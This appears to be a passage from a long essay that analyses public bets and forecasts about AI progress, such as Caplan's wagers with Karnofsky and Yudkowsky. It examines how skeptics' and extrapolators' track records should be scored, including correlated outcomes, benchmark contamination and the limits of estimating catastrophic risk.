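Bryan Caplan has a long-term bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to transform the world economy but isn't sure whether the result will be wonderful or terrible. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity, which took decades to show its full effect. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

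The bet favors Karnofsky if his chance of winning is above 1/6, the same threshold as for Remmelt. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of 7.2% a year. If growth stayed at 3% for the first ten years, it would have to average 11.5% for the next ten. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

He wins at either extreme, so he does not have to predict whether advanced AI will go well. But winning would not show that AI was the cause, since a nuclear war that halved output would also count.

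The bettors also considered output that statisticians might miss. If AI systems were building things in space for their own purposes, with no human buyer, Caplan would try to count that output. He is the judge, as he is for the exam bet, and he named three backups in case he cannot serve. If either man dies before the bet is settled, nobody pays, though the backups would still declare a winner.

### Paying first

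Karnofsky's bet works badly for the worst outcomes, because nobody can collect if AI kills everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks this outcome is likely, could lose money on an ordinary bet that it will happen but could never collect any.

Yudkowsky and Caplan reversed the usual order of payment in their 2017 bet on whether AI will end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by then. Yudkowsky can therefore spend the money before the catastrophe he expects, and Caplan makes a profit if it doesn't happen.

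At first sight, Yudkowsky's side has an implied probability of 50%, since he receives $100 and risks having to pay $200. That ignores 13 years of interest. If he can earn a return of r a year above inflation, and the chance of catastrophe is p, he gains on average when

100 × (1 + r)^13 > 200 × (1 − p)

If Yudkowsky earns no return on the $100, the bet is worth taking only if he puts the probability that the world ends above 50%. If he earns 2% a year, the threshold falls to 35%. At 5.5% a year the $100 grows to $200, and he would profit even if he thought the world was perfectly safe. The bet is in effect a loan at 5.5% interest above inflation that he need not repay if the world ends, so it is weak evidence of his probability unless one knows what else he could do with the money.

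The method also requires Caplan to trust Yudkowsky to pay 13 years later, and that trust matters more as the sum grows. The advance is also worth less to a pessimist than it seems, because someone who expects the world to end can already spend any savings. It mainly helps someone who wants to spend more than that and can't borrow on better terms.

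## What the scores can and cannot show about each side

People who expected faster progress have won most of the well-known AI bets that have been settled. Skeptics have done better on reliability, deployment and the economy, often by predicting that little would change. Judging either camp by these results requires assuming that the bettors resemble the people they stand for, that each result is independent evidence, that the tests measured what the camps disagreed about, and that accuracy in predicting next year's test scores carries over to larger questions.

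### Who bets, and which bets people remember

Most of the people who lost bets against AI, such as Caplan, Litt and Barnett, were not its best-known critics. Besiroglu lost as the cautious bettor in 2023 and won as the optimist in 2026, so a tally of extrapolators against skeptics would have to count him on both sides.

Publicity distorts the tally further. Suppose the camps made 40 bets at even odds and each won 20. A program that suddenly passes an exam makes a better story than a robot that still can't wash dishes, so writers might cover half of the extrapolators' wins and a tenth of the skeptics'. Readers would then hear of ten wins for the extrapolators and two for the skeptics, even though each camp won the same number of bets.

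Published predictions have a similar problem. Jessica Dai, discussing *AI 2027* with Saffron Huang in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, observed that anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right and can then argue that those were the important ones. She thought both camps explained away their misses. Forecasters of rapid progress could say that a failed prediction still fitted the general trend, while some critics responded to every new model by listing its mistakes, even though the models were plainly improving.

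Organizers can remove much of this distortion by fixing the questions before anyone knows the answers, as they did in the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey. In the tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave low probabilities to all four AI results, so publicity for surprising bets can't fully explain why cautious forecasters look bad on benchmarks. However, fixed questions do not guarantee a fair sample of people. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, written by a forecaster, warns that an organizer can get a convenient answer by asking leading questions, recruiting sympathetic forecasters and giving them no stake in being right.

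Some skeptics do put their views on record. *My AI Predictions for 2027* makes public forecasts so that its writer, who thought *AI 2027* was far off the mark, can fairly gloat at Christmas 2027 if proven right. One forecast is that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. That is a real risk for a skeptic to take, although people could argue over what "meaningfully" means. That argument could start soon, since METR estimates that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research.

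### Why some critics refuse to forecast

Many critics in AI ethics, which studies the harm that existing systems do, reject the contest altogether. In *AGI*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) went through *AI 2027* passage by passage. *AI 2027* had invited people who disagreed to say so publicly, so that everyone could see years later who was right. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, did not want to debate people whose every assumption seemed absurd, and said of the probabilities that "these numbers are completely made up." Bender said that the podcast's purpose was to ridicule such work.

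Skeptics such as Bender mainly make claims about what companies and researchers already do, so testing them doesn't require a dated prediction. In her 2026 article, Bender writes that the pursuit of general-purpose AI has led to the exploitation of the workers who prepare its data, and has lent respectability to ill-founded projects such as detecting "criminality" from photographs of faces. Journalists, courts and auditors can check these claims, and no benchmark score would make them more or less true. Caplan's loss to Barnett is therefore no evidence against them, even though Caplan and Bender both count as skeptics.

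Bender also argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since it covers protein-folding programs, chess engines and chatbots. If so, a question about what "AI" will do by 2030 is badly formed. Bettors can avoid this problem by naming the kind of system and the task, as most of the settled bets did.

Huang called trying to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", arguing that a polished story about the future makes people feel they cannot shape it. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that his group did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy, expected to have little influence, and would publish recommendations later. Huang thought he underrated his influence.

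Her concern has precedent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models largely drafted under human direction, gives the example of Moore's law, which chipmakers adopted as a shared schedule and Gordon Moore himself described as more or less self-fulfilling. Optimistic forecasts of AI can likewise attract the money and talent that make them come true. A correct forecast of AI spending may have helped cause that spending, which makes it weaker evidence of foresight.

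Others object to where the questions came from. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, trace the debate about AGI to 1990s science fiction and call its continuing influence a scandal. An idea's origin does not determine whether dated predictions about it come true, but it helps explain why these critics think the predictions are not worth scoring.

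A bet also benefits some people more than others. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues describes a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. A good forecasting record earns standing in that community, whereas a linguist who wins $500 from a blogger gains little standing among linguists. One skeptic about near-term AGI, discussing such bets online, raised more practical concerns about whether they were legal, whether the other side would pay, and whether a person without spare money should make them at all.

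These are good reasons not to bet, but critics who refuse to bet can still make forecasts. In the same episode, from April 2025, Hanna doubted the scenario's figures for computing power and asked whether Microsoft and many other companies weren't already scaling back their data centers. Spending on AI infrastructure has since grown enormously, and computing power was the part of *AI 2027* that stayed closest to schedule. Because Hanna asked a question, nobody would list it as a miss. Critics who don't write down their predictions avoid being scored on them, while Marcus, who publishes a list every year, gets all the blame.

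### Ten wins from one event

The gold medals that two AI systems won at the 2025 Olympiad gave Yudkowsky his lead over Christiano, met the terms of the $500 bet with Michael Vassar, completed one of the milestones that counted against Barnett, resolved a question in the 2022 tournament and gave the AI Forecast Ledger its only hit. Anyone adding up results would count these as five, though they all come from one contest in one week. Similarly, GPT-4 led both Barnett and Caplan to expect in 2023 that they would lose.

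Suppose an extrapolator thinks there is an 80% chance that language models will improve quickly over the next three years, and a skeptic thinks the chance is 20%. They make ten bets on topics such as exams, programming and mathematics. The extrapolator has a 90% chance of winning each bet if models improve quickly and a 10% chance if they don't, and wins all ten.

Before the bets, the extrapolator expects to win any one of them with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the skeptic puts that probability at 0.26. Someone who treated the ten results as independent would multiply the ratio 0.74/0.26 by itself ten times and favor the extrapolator by about 35,000 to 1. But all ten depend on the same event, so the correct ratio is

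(0.8 × 0.9^10 + 0.2 × 0.1^10) / (0.2 × 0.9^10 + 0.8 × 0.1^10) ≈ 4

| Bets won by the extrapolator | Odds in the extrapolator's favor, if the bets were independent | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 23 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |
| 10 | 35,000 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |

The odds in the extrapolator's favor can never pass 4 to 1, because the bets can at most show that models improved quickly, and the extrapolator gave that four times the probability that the skeptic did. After the third win, the other seven add almost nothing. Statisticians sometimes express this as an effective number of tests. For an observer who thought fast and slow progress equally likely, the correlation between any two of these bets is 0.64, so the ten bets count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.64), or about one and a half, independent bets.

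The extrapolators can fairly reply that the speed of further progress in language models was exactly what the camps disagreed about, so one result on that question is worth more than ten independent results on side issues. They can also point to forecasts made in different years. Forecasters start again from the new scores after each surprise, so they can underestimate again only if models keep improving. The crowd's forecasts for language benchmarks were far too low in 2022, about right in 2023 and mixed in 2025, and the expert panel's forecasts for 2026 have mostly proved too low. These four rounds are better evidence than four bets that GPT-4 settled, but they favor the extrapolators less strongly than a list of famous wins does.

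The skeptics' successes also depend on one another. Marcus counted separate points for predicting that AGI would not arrive, that agents would stay unreliable and that AI would replace less than a tenth of the workforce. A single fact, that AI systems still made too many mistakes to do most jobs unsupervised, would explain all three.

Forecasters can also err together. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives. Yet they treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and count the shift of all three toward earlier AGI dates as a strong signal. If the same people read the same METR chart before answering, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

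### Passing the test without settling the claim

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the image bet but denied that the win showed what Alexander said it did. The same disagreement can arise over any test that stands in for a larger claim. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus put a 96% chance on "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two skeptics agreed with the forecast, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought parity in that sense meant so little that the forecast had no consequences for policy.

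A high score may also reflect something other than the ability being tested. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option on MMLU questions 57% of the time, a sign that it may have seen the test in training. They also note that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Both benchmarks appear repeatedly in the scored forecasts. Outside language models, *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in validation and then failed in hospitals.

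The reply is that skeptics often chose the tests. Vitor thought generating the five pictures required a model of the world, Caplan wrote the midterms, and Litt made himself the judge of his own bet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a version of this argument, noting that researchers now struggle to build benchmarks that last and that many prominent claims about what people can do and AI can't have quickly proved false. A skeptic who abandons each test after an AI passes it is no longer making a falsifiable claim.

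Both arguments are sound, and a bias shared by the tests would reconcile them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think there is one. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where anyone can easily verify success and on open-ended ones. Bets need outcomes that both parties can check. If the chasm is real, bets therefore favor the tasks on which AI has improved fastest, and the extrapolators' record makes them look more accurate than they are, even when every bet is fair.

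Their evidence comes from a "shadow evaluation" that they and their colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each, and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. According to the researchers' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budgets. When they found problems through their own automatic reviews, they mostly added caveats.

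Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers say that they are known for doubting explosive AI progress and that this could have influenced the study. One reader pointed out that the experiment tested a model together with the software that managed its time and budget, so better software might remove some of the failures. One experiment also cannot show that a gap is growing, which would take the same evaluation at several dates, preferably with reviewers who did not know which papers came from people. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment regularly but have not promised blind review.

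The size of the gap matters because of a rule known as Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI makes half of a research project a hundred times faster and leaves the rest alone, the project goes only about twice as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98

If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the project goes about nine times as fast. An extrapolator and a skeptic could therefore agree on every benchmark and still disagree widely about the consequences, because they differ on how much of the work is open-ended.

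Extrapolators can point to revenue as evidence that AI is useful outside tests. Companies pay for AI, and its developers' sales have grown faster than forecasters expected. A skeptic in one forum discussion answered that video games also earn a lot of money without automating anyone's job. The comparison is too dismissive of software that businesses buy to get work done, but the skeptic is right that sales figures do not measure how much work AI has done.

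The camps are closer on this question than their arguments suggest. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint text from both sides, Kapoor et al. (2025) expect models to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. The second forecast has a date and would be worth turning into a bet. It is now in tension with the *AI 2027* group's newer expectation of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

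### From test scores to catastrophe

In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy showed no correlation with their long-run views. Some people treat a good record of forecasting benchmark results as a reason to trust the same forecasters about whether AI will destroy humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could justify that trust.

They see three ways to arrive at a probability. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, but there is no such theory for AI. Astronomers use both methods for asteroids. They estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of small ones, and use a physical model to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a catastrophe. For AI, that leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which varied widely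 in the tournament. After months of argument, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers from a forecaster's track record. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

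These numbers are so large because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out. A similar rough calculation then gives about 110,000 forecasts for the logarithmic score and 80,000 for the Brier score, or only about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Larger exaggerations would show up sooner. If one person gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated disasters, another gave each a one-in-a-million chance, and none happened, that outcome would be about 150 times as likely under the second person's forecasts. Scores can therefore detect exaggeration of rare dangers in principle. The first objection still stands, because there are not 500 past events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and skill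 at judging earthquakes may not carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates run high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimates so harshly that an unsure forecaster has reason to answer near the top of the range. This last point is weaker than the others. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should say about 5%, because that is the average and both scoring rules reward it. The answer is high because one of the possibilities is high, which is not a bias.

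In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't require a set of similar events. This defends the numbers as meaningful but gives a government no reason to rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely accept that people may put probabilities on unique events, but they object to restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to those people.

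A product manager at Metaculus gave a more practical defense. On December 15, 2021, the site's forecasters gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The figure reached 70% on February 11, when some newspapers were still predicting no war, and Russia invaded on February 24. The crowd handled an event without close precedent well, but the invasion was weeks away and forecasters could see troops gathering. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* puts the limit of useful forecasting at perhaps a few years in geopolitics and suggests it may be much shorter in AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed forecasts.

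The product manager also argued that numbers make disagreements clearer. An example in the same reply unintentionally supports this, because it contains a mistake that nobody could have found if it had only said "very unlikely". It describes someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid at 1%, and who would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure.

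Others doubt that combining opinions helps when the opinions are so poorly supported. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* quotes the analyst Ben Landau-Taylor, who cites work by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock to argue that questions about the arrival of AGI fall far short of the conditions under which pooled forecasts are useful. It also quotes Tyler Cowen telling people who fear ruin by AI to submit formal models to peer review. Both ask forecasters for the reasoning behind a probability, which scoring rules do not measure.

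The most damaging reply came from Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of catastrophe. Englander pointed out that if nobody can estimate that risk, they can't know whether restrictions would increase it. They have a partial defense, since they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. But that is a principle about how governments should act, and no forecasting record could confirm or refute it.

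Another reader asked what policies the probabilities assume. Climate forecasts can compare a world that cuts emissions with one that doesn't, but AI has no obvious "do nothing" case to measure a policy against, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A figure of 3% could mean the risk if governments act or if they don't, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to act.

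Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments could use forecasts to prepare for several AI futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is, as military planners do for a war over Taiwan. Governments would also choose warning signs in advance, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones like this. Past bets and surveys can help a government judge how soon a warning sign might appear, but not how much danger would follow.
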